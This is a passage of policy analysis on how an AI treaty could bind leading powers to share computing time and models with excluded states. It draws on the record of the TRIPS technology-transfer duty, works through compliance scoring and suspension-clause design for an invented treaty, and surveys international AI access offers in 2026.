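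Developed countries have to encourage transfers, but they do not have to ensure that any technology arrives. Watal and Caminero (2018), in *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement*, point out that WTO members have never agreed on a definition of "technology transfer" or "incentives". In 2000 the United States argued that a country whose existing policies met the duty did not have to do anything more.

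Developed countries first reported on their incentives in 1999, and the WTO council responsible for TRIPS made annual reports compulsory in 2003. Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, reviewed every report submitted from 1999 to 2007. The reports described 292 separate programmes. Only 90 of these, or 31 per cent, specifically targeted least developed countries in the WTO. Of those 90, 64 involved technology transfer, so 22 per cent of all reported programmes fitted the purpose of Article 66.2.

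Moon used a generous definition that counted scholarships in technical subjects and support for schools, so a stricter one would have produced a lower figure. But her study measured how well the reports matched the duty, not how much technology reached poor countries. A country could pad its report with irrelevant projects and still run one very good programme.

Much of the padding was ordinary aid reported under Article 66.2. Australia listed about $300 million in governance aid without identifying any technology in it. Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries benefit from other donors' programmes. Spain included a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin American countries, none of which Moon counted as least developed. Only Sweden claimed that Article 66.2 had directly led to a particular programme.

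Relabelling matters because the poor countries may have received nothing extra for accepting the patent rules. Moon could not tell whether they had, because the reports gave no baseline. Her updated analysis, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011), found little evidence of significant new incentives beyond business as usual. Watal and Caminero likewise found it hard to identify anything that developed countries did because of Article 66.2. A donor could answer that the article never required its incentives to be new, which is a respectable defence on the wording alone.

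The reports became clearer over time, partly because the least developed countries (LDCs) proposed a standard format in 2011. But the 2016 reports still included electoral support for Zambia and satellite monitoring of landslides in Nepal. These projects may have been valuable, but the first in particular has little obvious connection with a technological base. In a 2018 submission, the LDC Group complained that many programmes still named recipients outside the group, and that the programmes meant for its members did not result in technology transfer.

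The council had received 337 reports by 2020, according to Wu and Chiang (2021), but it is still unclear whether the duty works. Watal and Caminero found that no recipient country had given the council an assessment of whether the incentives had worked in practice. Small delegations often lacked the time to study the reports. When Bangladesh said in 2003 that the reports fell short, the United States asked what was wrong with its own reports and never got an answer. Recipients also struggled to obtain evidence. The European Communities refused to supply the terms of technology deals, partly because companies regarded them as confidential.

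Members agreed in 2000 to consider an illustrative list of suitable incentives. They were still discussing one in April 2026, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026). The current proposal comes from the G-90, a coalition that includes the African and least developed countries. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) supports the list as a practical step. The list would make reports easier to compare, but it would create no new obligations, so a donor could ignore it without breaking any rule.

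The least developed countries did get relief from their own TRIPS duties. In 2001 Zambia argued that these countries might need more time to apply TRIPS if Article 66.2 was not giving them a technological base. WTO members have repeatedly agreed to extend the exemption, without finding that any donor had failed, and it now runs until July 2034 for most TRIPS duties. The exemption protects the poorest countries from the cost of the patent rules but does little to bring them the technology.

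### A remedy that frightens its intended beneficiaries

A WTO member could in principle challenge minimal performance by bringing a *non-violation complaint*. In this type of case, the member argues that another member's conduct has deprived it of a benefit it could expect from an agreement, even though nobody broke a specific rule. A least developed country might argue that relabelled aid had deprived it of the technology it was promised.

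Yet many developing countries wanted to keep these complaints out of TRIPS because they feared that richer members would use them against lawful health policies, such as letting a local company make a patented medicine during an epidemic. According to South Centre, only the United States and Switzerland had expressed reservations about continuing the temporary ban on such complaints. The ban lapsed on 30 March 2026, when ministers failed to agree on an extension. *Pending the Moratorium* (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026) argues that the complaints are still not automatically available.

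Developing countries are understandably cautious about a broad test based on disappointed expectations. It might cover a donor that delivers very little, but a powerful member with more lawyers could also use it to justify retaliating against developing countries.

### Equipment that nobody can run

A donor can also do the minimum while delivering real goods. It might send scanners to a hospital without training anyone to operate them, or to a town without reliable electricity. If deliveries are measured by counting machines at the port, this one would count as complete even if the scanners never left their crates.

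The leading powers could also meet a promise of computing time with Nvidia's A100, an older chip that performs roughly a third as many operations per second as an H100 in a number format common in training. One hundred million A100 hours would equal only about 32 million H100 hours. If companies replaced their best model every four months, a model that reached excluded states on day 180 would meet the deadline but already be out of date. Usage limits could make it even less useful. In a country of 50 million, a daily cap of 10,000 requests would allow one request a day for every 5,000 people.

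Computing credits that expire are even easier to waste. Suppose an excluded state receives its full 2.5 million hours on 1 December and loses any it has not used by the end of the month. To use them all, it would have to run about 3,360 chips continuously. If it had only enough trained staff and prepared data to run 300, it would use about 9 per cent of the hours, and the leading powers could still report full delivery.

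Some of these restrictions have honest explanations. Usage limits can prevent misuse, and older chips are adequate for many jobs. The leading powers' motives may be as hard to prove as those of a state accused of inventing a grievance.

### Measuring outcomes as well as deliveries

Outcome measures can show that a delivery recorded as complete has little practical value. For computing time, they might include the hours local researchers used and whether they finished their planned work. In 2011, the least developed countries proposed a format for donors to report outcomes and impact as well as budgets and types of technology.

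But outcomes also depend on the recipient. If an excluded state uses only one million of its 2.5 million hours, the credits may have expired too quickly, or the government may have failed to hire engineers. Allowing suspension for low use alone would replace a loophole for the leading powers with one for excluded states, because a government could neglect its own preparations and then cite the low use as grounds for suspension.

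Comparing recipients would help separate these causes. If 35 of the 40 excluded states used most of their hours on the same terms, the problem in the other five was probably local. If nearly all 40 used less than half, the terms would deserve more suspicion, although a shortage of engineers across all of them could produce the same pattern. Collecting the evidence also takes staff, and Moon warned against adding work for delegations that were already understaffed.

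A safer clause would let poor outcomes trigger an investigation, but would base any finding of failure on things the leading powers control, such as the type of chip, the usage limits and the expiry date. An excluded state could also run a standard test job when the computing hours arrived. A failed test would be good evidence that the delivery was unusable, if someone had checked the state's own network first.

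## Which access and sharing duties could leading AI powers be held to?

An excluded state can prove that a delivery was unusable only if the treaty defines what the leading powers had to deliver. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, distinguishes three kinds of benefit. Leading states could share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They could give foreign users access to finished systems through an app, through an interface that connects the model to other software, or by releasing the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has these and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. Or leading states could share money, such as part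 of the AI companies' profits or of the tax on them.

Governments may want sharing for different reasons. It could speed up growth in poorer countries and give them what the paper calls technological self-determination, the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. It could also serve the leading states by rewarding others for joining a safety agreement or by winning customers for their companies. A government that mainly wants growth may prefer cash, which it can spend on anything. One that wants independence has more use for chips and engineers. A leading power that wants influence has reason to offer hosted models, because it can cut them off.

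Dennis and colleagues see this last possibility as one of five problems with sharing. A country that builds its public services on a foreign model is more vulnerable if the supplier breaks its promise than if the supplier had never made one, and the supplier can extract concessions by threatening to withdraw access. Sharing may also be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, too costly for governments to carry out, or unacceptable to states that regard AI as a strategic asset, and it may spread dangerous capabilities.

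### Giving each promise a unit and a baseline

A measurable duty needs a unit, a deadline, a baseline to count from, and data that both sides can check. The baseline matters because companies already sell AI abroad without a treaty. In January 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, though not in some areas of Ukraine, according to Dennis and colleagues. For most countries, a duty to open ChatGPT within 180 days would have added nothing, but a duty to keep it open would have had some value. A treaty should therefore count the days a model stays available as well as the days before it arrives.

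Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading power could also create its own baseline by restricting trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offering to relax the restriction as a benefit. Drafters could prevent this by measuring access against its level on a date before the negotiations began.

The table lists eight possible duties. Its figures are illustrations, except for the 100 million hours a year and the 180-day limit, which come from the invented treaty.

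| Duty | Unit | Baseline | Deadline | Data source | Can a government deliver it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver computing time | H100-equivalent hours | What the state already bought | 25 million hours each quarter | Provider's meters and recipient's receipts | Yes, by buying it |
| Make that time usable | Share of hours that pass a standard test job | 95 per cent | Day of delivery | Test that reviewers can repeat | Yes, through its purchase contracts |
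| Open new models | Days from release at home to access abroad | Home release date | 180 days, then without a break | Test accounts in each state | Only with legal power over companies |
| Keep versions and limits equal | Differences in version, usage limits and refusals | Same product at home | Monthly check | Identical tests run in both places | Only with legal power over companies |
| Release weights | Days from release at home to publication | Home release date | Three years, if the model passes a safety test | Public download | Difficult if a company owns the model |
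| Pay money | Inflation-adjusted dollars received | Average aid before the treaty | 31 March each year | Fund's bank records | Yes, once its legislature approves |
| Train people | Graduates working in AI at home a year later | Number in the year before the treaty | Yearly | Course and employment records | Partly; it can pay for courses |
| Share safety testing | Outside testers with access before release | Number before the treaty | 30 days before release | Signed test reports | Yes, if it runs the tests |

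Whether a leading power provides computing time or chips can matter as much as how much it provides. It can switch off computing time in its own data centres, but it would struggle to recover chips it had shipped abroad. Chips therefore suit a recipient that fears the supplier will default, though a supplier would worry about shipping them if it feared misuse.

Equal access may also be unaffordable. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of a leading model in early 2025 cost about $18 a month, which was 9 per cent of monthly economic output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, so these percentages are probably out of date, but a treaty might still have to specify a price as well as a model version.

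Counting the graduates who stay in the country is harder than counting the certificates awarded, but more informative. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 remained there. A leading power could object that it can't control emigration, and a fair target would allow for that.

Giving other states seats in safety testing would address their demand for a say in shaping AI, beyond access to it. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said during the UN's annual debates in September 2026 that developing countries could not be "reduced to the role of mere users". Dennis and colleagues treat a say in governance as a further benefit to share. They cite a UN review of seven international AI agreements and statements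 that found 118 countries had joined none of them. Testing seats would also give excluded states their own evidence about whether a model is too dangerous to share.

### What a government can promise on behalf of its companies

Private companies own most frontier models and many of the chips, but a treaty binds governments. Drafters therefore have to choose between two types of duty. A state breaches a *duty of result* if the promised thing does not happen, but it breaches a *duty of effort* only if it did not try hard enough. The Paris Agreement combines them, since countries must file climate targets but need only try to meet them.

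A promise only to "encourage" access would have the same weakness as the technology-transfer article in TRIPS. Under a duty of result, the government bears the risk that a company refuses, and it is better placed than an excluded state to influence the company.

Money and computing time suit a duty of result, because a government can buy the hours if no company donates them. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the promised 100 million hours would cost the two powers $200 million a year. They would still need a budget, and an American president cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. Congress's reluctance to pay for fuel oil contributed to the delays in the 1994 deal with North Korea.

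The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests adapting a vaccine funding scheme for AI. Under the scheme, donor governments make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank turns the pledges into bonds and sells them to investors, so the vaccine programme gets its money immediately. A government would probably find it harder to stop paying, because it would be letting down bondholders as well as poor countries.

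Governments would need more legal authority to provide access to models. An export licence allows a company to sell abroad but doesn't require it to. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put certain orders ahead of a company's other business, but its purpose is national defence, and using it to supply ordinary researchers in 40 countries would likely be challenged in court. Forcing a company to publish its model weights would be harder still. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government might owe the company a great deal of compensation. China's government has more informal influence over its companies and owns large telecoms firms that run data centres, so it may find the computing duty easier to meet.

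An AI treaty could itself provide the missing power. If it requires leading powers to license large training runs, their laws could require a company to give foreign access to its last model on time before it gets a licence to train the next one. Buyers can also set conditions directly. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Excluded states with attractive markets could likewise make timely model access a condition of market entry.

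Ratification alone may not change domestic law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom it had not told of their right to consular help. Four years later, the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that this ruling did not bind Texas courts without an act of Congress, and that the president could not impose it on them alone. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so the United States would still be responsible if Congress never passed the access rules. But excluded states would do better to insist that those laws be passed before their cap begins.

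### What is on offer in late 2026

The largest American offer is an export programme, described in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Groups of companies put together packages of chips, models and applications, and US officials present the approved ones to foreign buyers. Companies had filed 78 applications by July 2026. Support for an approved package "may include" diplomatic backing, federal finance and faster export licensing, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Applications were open from 1 April to 30 June, but the statement gives no dates for approvals or deliveries.

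These packages are goods for sale, and the International Trade Administration describes the customers as "trusted partners". A buyer will have a contract with the suppliers that a court may enforce, but a country that can't afford a package, or that Washington does not trust, gets no right to anything. Federal finance could help, though it started from a low base, with the US export bank approving less than $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues.

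US restrictions on AI are more definite than US offers of access. Export controls bind companies and carry penalties, but they limit sales without guaranteeing supply, and they can change quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have put conditions on exports of the most advanced model weights and limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. The US government has also restricted access to finished systems, for example with an order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

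The commitments from the February 2026 summit in India, including the charter on fairly priced chips, are voluntary. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. His target was $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue (UN News, 2026). That is about 15 times the assumed yearly cost of the computing time in the invented treaty.

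The fund remains a proposal. In its 2025 report, the United Nations suggested initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of the least prepared countries over two to four years. Each would get a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. Contributions would be voluntary. The report suggests tying some payments to measured milestones that recipients would have to reach, but donors would have no targets to meet. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the wider effort, shows that officials met a deadline of 25 September 2025 for delivering the report.

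Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of graphics processors (GPUs), chips commonly used for AI, so that every country would have basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* ("Greatest transfer of power in human history") reports that the summit's declaration is a political appeal without firm funding and names no donors for the fund. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December.

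A UN-supported network for AI training and cooperation already has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). But the number of centres is a poor measure of how many people they train, and no leading power is obliged to give the network a set amount.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has fixed meeting dates but no commitments to deliver AI resources. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 so that governments could exchange good practice and develop common approaches. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the chairs' summary of the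 first session calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and for building capacity as well as access. Excluded states can cite the summary, but it doesn't assign the investment to anyone.

None of these international offers combines a binding duty, a delivery date and a measured quantity. The American programme may well put more hardware in foreign data centres than the UN proposals do, at least for countries that can pay. But an excluded state that promised not to train large models in return for any of these offers would be relying on goodwill.

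### When access itself is dangerous

A leading power may have a good reason to miss an access deadline. A model that helps a hospital design a drug might also help someone design a pathogen, and an attack or outbreak could cross borders. Dennis and colleagues accept that such harm could outweigh all the benefits of sharing. They add that poorer countries might suffer most, having less money for prevention and recovery. Excluded states therefore also have reason not to want unlimited access for everyone.

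Sharing can also intensify competition. If it narrows the gap between a leading state and a lagging one, the lagging state may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. The invented treaty's training cap should prevent this while it holds. Sharing computing time raises a similar worry, because one state's yearly share is almost enough for a training run at the cap. Cloud providers could classify customers' jobs to spot forbidden training, but that would also let foreign companies see some of what local researchers are doing.

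Leading powers can withhold either a finished model's most dangerous functions or the whole model. A hosted version might refuse detailed requests about pathogens or hacking but still translate, tutor and write ordinary software, so excluded states would keep most of what they were promised. Determined users would sometimes get around the refusals. The refusals would also block some legitimate work, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons maker may ask similar questions. Dennis and colleagues doubt that developers can easily separate out the capabilities that matter for national security, and think the remaining benefits could be limited.

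Withholding the whole model protects better against foreign misuse, but it denies the excluded states everything they were owed. It also gives the leading powers an easy excuse, because almost any strong model has some dangerous use. The excuse is least convincing when a company sells the full model to ordinary customers at home, since a criminal there could misuse it too.

A treaty could test a leading power's claim that it is withholding an AI function for security reasons by requiring equal treatment. If the home government restricts the function to approved laboratories and security agencies, equivalent institutions in excluded states should be able to apply under the same security rules. If it has banned the function for everyone, excluded states lack nothing that home customers have. The leading powers could reasonably insist on inspecting an applicant's security first, because a stolen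 password in one ministry could give criminals the same access.

Withholding functions is the better default for hosted models, because the developer can tighten the filter or close an account if it discovers a new danger. It can't do this once people have downloaded the weights. Delaying their release by three years gives others time to prepare defences, but it doesn't make a dangerous model harmless. A duty to release weights should therefore apply only to models that pass an independent safety test.

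Sometimes the whole model may be too dangerous to share, even with a filter. The leading powers could then owe a substitute, such as extra computing time for approved work. If the substitute were as burdensome as sharing the model, they would have less reason to exaggerate the danger. Recipients also need some control. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to be able to shut off AI systems they have bought, according to Berliner Zeitung. A state that did so shouldn't be able to count the days without the system as the supplier's default.

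### Scoring one year

In the third year of the invented treaty, the leading powers delivered 60 million accelerator-hours. Suppose that in the fourth year they deliver 82 million of the 100 million they owe. They also release three models, two of which reach the excluded states by the 180-day deadline, while the third arrives 60 days late. Whether this counts as compliance depends on the rule the treaty uses.

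| Rule | Computing time | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every promise in full | 18 million hours short | One late | Failure |
| At least 80 million hours, and no model more than 90 days late | 2 million hours to spare | 30 days to spare | Pass |
| At least 90 per cent of each promise | 82 per cent | 67 per cent on time | Failure |
| Average of at least 80 per cent, with no credit for a late model | 82 per cent | 67 per cent | Failure, at 74 per cent |
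| Average of at least 80 per cent, with credit reduced in proportion to the delay | 82 per cent | 89 per cent | Pass, at 85 per cent |
| Missing hours from the third year still owed | 82 of 140 million hours, or 59 per cent | One late | Failure |
| Serious effort | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Open |

The two averages differ only in how they treat the late model. If it earns no credit, the powers score 67 per cent for the three models. If it loses a third of its credit, because 60 days is a third of 180, they score 89 per cent. Averages also let one benefit make up for another. Powers that delivered every promised hour of computing time could open one model in three late, or never open it, and still score 83 per cent overall when late models earn no credit. Separate tests for computing time and models would prevent this.

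The 80-million-hour threshold allows for a bad month, but it also lets the powers save a fifth of the cost every year by delivering only that much. They would have less reason to do so if they still owed the missing hours.

Under a duty of effort, the reviewers would have to ask why 18 million hours were missing. If the powers had ordered 100 million hours and a supplier's data centre had burned down, they might have met the duty. But the missing hours would have cost $36 million elsewhere at the assumed price, so the reviewers could ask why the powers had not bought them.

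The total can also meet the target while some states receive far less than their share. If the powers split 82 million hours equally among the 40 states, each gets 2.05 million, or 82 per cent of its share. But they could instead give 32 friendly states the full 2.5 million each and the other eight 250,000 each, a tenth of what they were owed. Both splits pass the 80-million-hour test, but only the equal one would pass a rule that required 80 per cent for each state.

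It also helps to test the two suppliers separately. If one leading power delivered its full 50 million hours and the other delivered only 32 million of its 50 million, both would pass a joint test at 80 per cent, because together they delivered 82 per cent. Under separate tests at the same threshold, the second would fail because it delivered only 64 per cent. Separate tests also prevent a power that delivered in full from being blamed for its partner's default.

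Even the total of 82 million hours may be inaccurate. If 5 per cent of those hours failed the standard test job, only 77.9 million would count, and the powers would fall below the threshold. If the meters could be off by 3 per cent, the true total might be as low as 79.5 million. With a result this close, the reviewers should check the records again before they announce a finding.

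## How would a suspension clause in an AI treaty work, and would states accept it?

States can agree in advance that a duty stops when promised support doesn't arrive. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention allows parties to suspend a treaty under the treaty's own terms. A state that follows those terms commits no breach, because the duty doesn't apply during the suspension.

Under Article 44 of the Convention, a treaty right to suspend covers the whole treaty unless the text provides otherwise. An excluded state that wanted to withhold a fee would have to suspend everything, including its own claim to computing time, so the suspension clause should name the duties that can be suspended. During a suspension, Article 72 bars parties from obstructing the treaty's return to operation, so a state that stopped enforcing AI patents could not use the pause to cancel them permanently.

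### Building the clause

In the fourth year of the invented treaty, the leading powers delivered 82 million of the 100 million accelerator-hours they owed and opened one of three new models 60 days late. Suppose each power supplied half the hours and all 40 excluded states received equal shares.

The clause needs a numerical definition of default. A power could be in default if it delivers less than 90 per cent of the 1.25 million hours it owes each state, or if it opens a model more than 30 days late. Each power delivered 1.025 million hours per state, or 82 per cent, so both would be in default. The power responsible for the late model would have defaulted on both counts.

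An excluded state would then have 60 days from the end of the year to give written notice, so that governments couldn't save up old shortfalls for a convenient moment. The notice should name the missed delivery and the duty the state plans to suspend, so that the leading powers know what they stand to lose.

They would have 30 days to cure the default. Running 18 million chip-hours of work in that time would occupy 25,000 chips nonstop, and many recipients couldn't use the hours that quickly. The clause should therefore accept a credit that the state can use over the following year. The late model would already be open by the time of the notice, so the power responsible could instead owe extra computing time for each day of delay.

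Meanwhile, an independent panel would check the records and report within 60 days of the notice. If the state gave notice on 1 February, it would have an answer by 2 April.

The duties a state may suspend should mainly benefit the leading powers and be easy to restart. They could include paying royalties and treaty fees, enforcing AI patents, and supplying commercial data. The treaty should separately list the duties that continue whatever the leading powers do, such as observing the training cap, admitting inspectors, reporting accidents, and protecting finished models from theft. Inspection belongs on this list because nobody could otherwise verify that a state was still observing the cap.

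The response also has to be proportionate but large enough to deter default. At the assumed price of $2 an hour, each state is short $900,000 worth of computing time, so the leading powers save $36 million by defaulting on all 40 states. If the panel is right nine times in ten, suspension must cost the leading powers at least $45 million to outweigh that saving. A limit of 1.5 times the missing value would let each state withhold $1.35 million, or $54 million in total. The clause would still deter default if six states chose not to act, but not if seven did. It would also fail if the states owed the leading powers too little to withhold that much.

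The suspended duty should resume without a vote. If the leading powers credited all the missing hours and the compensation for the late model on 20 May, the state would start paying again on 21 May. It would keep the payments it had withheld, because if it had to hand them over, the leading powers would lose only a few weeks' interest.

### The same year under three other rules

A clause modeled on the Montreal Protocol would refer the shortfall to a meeting of the parties. The better model within Article 5 is paragraph 4, which, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, lets a developing country notify the Secretariat if it cannot obtain an adequate supply of the controlled chemicals before its limits on them begin. The country doesn't have to show that it can't meet those limits. Paragraph 6 would be a poor model because it requires a state to be unable to comply.

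An excluded state that used such a procedure in February would wait until the November meeting for a decision on "appropriate action", and all its duties would continue in the meantime. Under Montreal's voting rule, either leading power could block a decision about the missing 18 million hours, because a majority of the two powers requires both. The state might still get a promise of faster deliveries, since neither power would want to defend its record in front of 40 governments.

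Under a WTO-type rule, the duty would not apply until the support arrived. The WTO's test is a lack of capacity, which doesn't suit the cap. The AI treaty could instead apply the cap each year only after the previous year's hours had arrived. On 1 January of the fifth year, all 40 states would then be free to train above the cap until they received the last of the 18 million hours, even if a fire at a data centre had caused the shortfall.

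This version would put the most pressure on the leading powers but would also be the most dangerous. It works much better for duties that a state needs help to perform, such as the data-centre audits.

The third option is to let each state judge for itself. A state could read its meter on 31 December and suspend a duty the next day. But forty governments might disagree about whether the same delivery was sufficient. In the fourth year, a state that expected every promised hour would see a failure, while the leading powers could argue that 82 per cent was close enough.

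*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper on how such agreements should end, mentions a recent case in which a state decided for itself that it could suspend a treaty. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, accusing the United States of non-compliance. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia kept to the limits on warheads but refused inspections and stopped exchanging data, and the United States then withheld some of its own data. Each side lost much of its ability to check whether the other was keeping to the limits.

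Letting a state judge for itself whether the other side has missed its promises is safer for small payments. The state could withhold a fee at once and let the panel review the decision afterwards. If the panel disagreed, the state would pay the fee with interest.

### Nine months is a long time in AI

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, was doubling roughly every four months. If the trend continued, that length would grow 4.8-fold between a notice in February and a meeting in November. If AI systems could complete eight-hour tasks at the time of the notice, they could complete 38-hour tasks by the time the parties met.

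The growth would be 2.4-fold if the doubling time were seven months, and eightfold if it were three. The length of task a model can complete is also only a rough guide to how useful or dangerous it is. But even at the slowest of these rates, the supplier would probably have replaced the model by the time a government was arguing about access to it in November.

| Procedure | Wait | Growth in task length, doubling every four months |
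|---|---|---|
| Answer to a complaint in Scher and colleagues' draft | 5 days | 1.03 times |
| Panel finding in the clause above | 60 days | 1.4 times |
| Withdrawal notice proposed by Finke | 4 months | 2 times |
| WTO expert group, from request to recommendation | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Montreal-type notice in February, meeting in November | 9 months | 4.8 times |
| Withdrawal notice in Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | 8 times |

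Scher and colleagues took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. It allows ten days, but they chose five because digital developments spread quickly. They hope that parties will then wait for a ruling before taking drastic action. A panel that has to test chips and compare usage logs could hardly finish in five days, but it doesn't need nine months.

Models lose value through delay much faster than computing time does. An hour of computing time that arrives in November is still useful, although the researchers who needed it in February may have moved on. But even if a model arrives on time, 180 days after its release, the newest model would handle tasks almost three times as long, assuming task length doubles every four months. The clause should therefore set shorter deadlines for disputes over models than for disputes over computing time.

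Finke's four-month notice period addresses a different danger, that a state outside the treaty starts building data centres to catch up. The members, which he assumes include China and the NATO countries, would then need time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. He recommends four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. That is shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

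His reasoning is sensible for withdrawal, which ends a state's restraint. But it doesn't show that a state should wait four months before withholding a fee, because other states don't need that time to build a data centre in response.

Finke also surveyed earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, several nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly regulated how a single state could leave, with notice periods of three months to two years. (He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but its Article X requires three.) Drafters of an AI treaty therefore have many models for withdrawal but few for a limit that loosens in stages.

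Finke calls a rule for loosening a limit a *relaxation condition* and judges such conditions by four criteria. In order of importance, they are how accurately the condition tracks the danger, how much freedom it leaves states, how easily the parties can verify it, and whether it has worked before. A rule that lifted the training cap after a missed delivery would be easy to verify, since the parties can count the hours of computing time delivered. But it would track the danger badly, because a shortage of computing time doesn't make large models any safer. This is another reason to suspend fees or patent enforcement instead of the cap, since neither protects people from dangerous AI.

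Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. He doesn't discuss what would happen if promised support failed to arrive, but his plan would give excluded states some leverage. Before agreeing to an extension, they could compare five years of deliveries with the promises. Non-nuclear states could have done the same if they had not extended the NPT indefinitely. But refusing an extension would end the cap for everyone, so the threat to refuse might not be credible.

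### Where the ozone comparison holds

With both ozone and AI, a few rich countries have something that others need and want those others to accept limits. The Montreal Protocol's success shows that countries can combine restraint with support for decades. But Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so governments could adopt a convention in 1985 that mainly promised research and agree on binding cuts two years later. Because AI is advancing faster, he would impose limits from the start and work out the conditions for relaxing them afterwards.

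The substitutes also differ in whether they can be withdrawn. A factory that had switched to a new refrigerant could keep using it whatever its donors did next, but computing time in a foreign data centre, or a model that runs there, is available only while the supplier provides it. An excluded state could receive everything it was owed for ten years and then lose access. A lasting suspension clause is therefore more important for AI than it was for ozone, at least until excluded states have enough hardware and models of their own.

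Use of the banned chemicals was easier to detect from outside than AI training is, because training leaves no comparable evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and others later used air measurements to trace much of it to eastern China. Inspectors can look for large clusters of chips and heavy electricity use, but better training methods could let developers build capable models with less hardware. This difficulty is a strong reason to continue inspections during a dispute.

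Supply is even more concentrated in AI than it was in refrigeration chemicals. That makes the cap easier to enforce, but it may also let the leading powers restrain excluded states by cutting off their chips instead of paying for their consent. The industrial countries couldn't do this with China and India, which could make CFCs themselves.

A lapse in an AI treaty's cap would also be harder to undo. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so countries can't take back their emissions, but one country's extra tonnes do only a little damage. The ozone parties could therefore give a struggling country two more years at little risk. If a single AI model might cause a catastrophe, the parties to an AI treaty could not be as patient.

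### The leading powers

The leading powers could object that the clause punishes them for events they don't fully control, such as Congress refusing to pay for the computing time. They would also give 40 governments a legal way to withhold payments and patent protection.

The best reply is that the clause limits what they can lose. In the example, they could lose $54 million, they have a month to avoid that loss, and the cap stays in place. Without a clause, an aggrieved state could respond less predictably or leave the treaty. This argument will persuade only a government that wants the excluded states' restraint enough to pay for it.

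The United States does not appear to want such a treaty. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In September he had told the United Nations that the dangers were vastly overblown, The Straits Times reported. A government that holds this view has little reason to offer other countries access in exchange for restraint.

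Xi Jinping has been more sympathetic to countries without frontier AI. In July he warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries build their capabilities, The Daily Jagran reports. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. But in these statements he has not proposed a delivery date for this help or a penalty for missing it.

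The two governments' new dialogue on AI is narrower still. In *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both sides describe it as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

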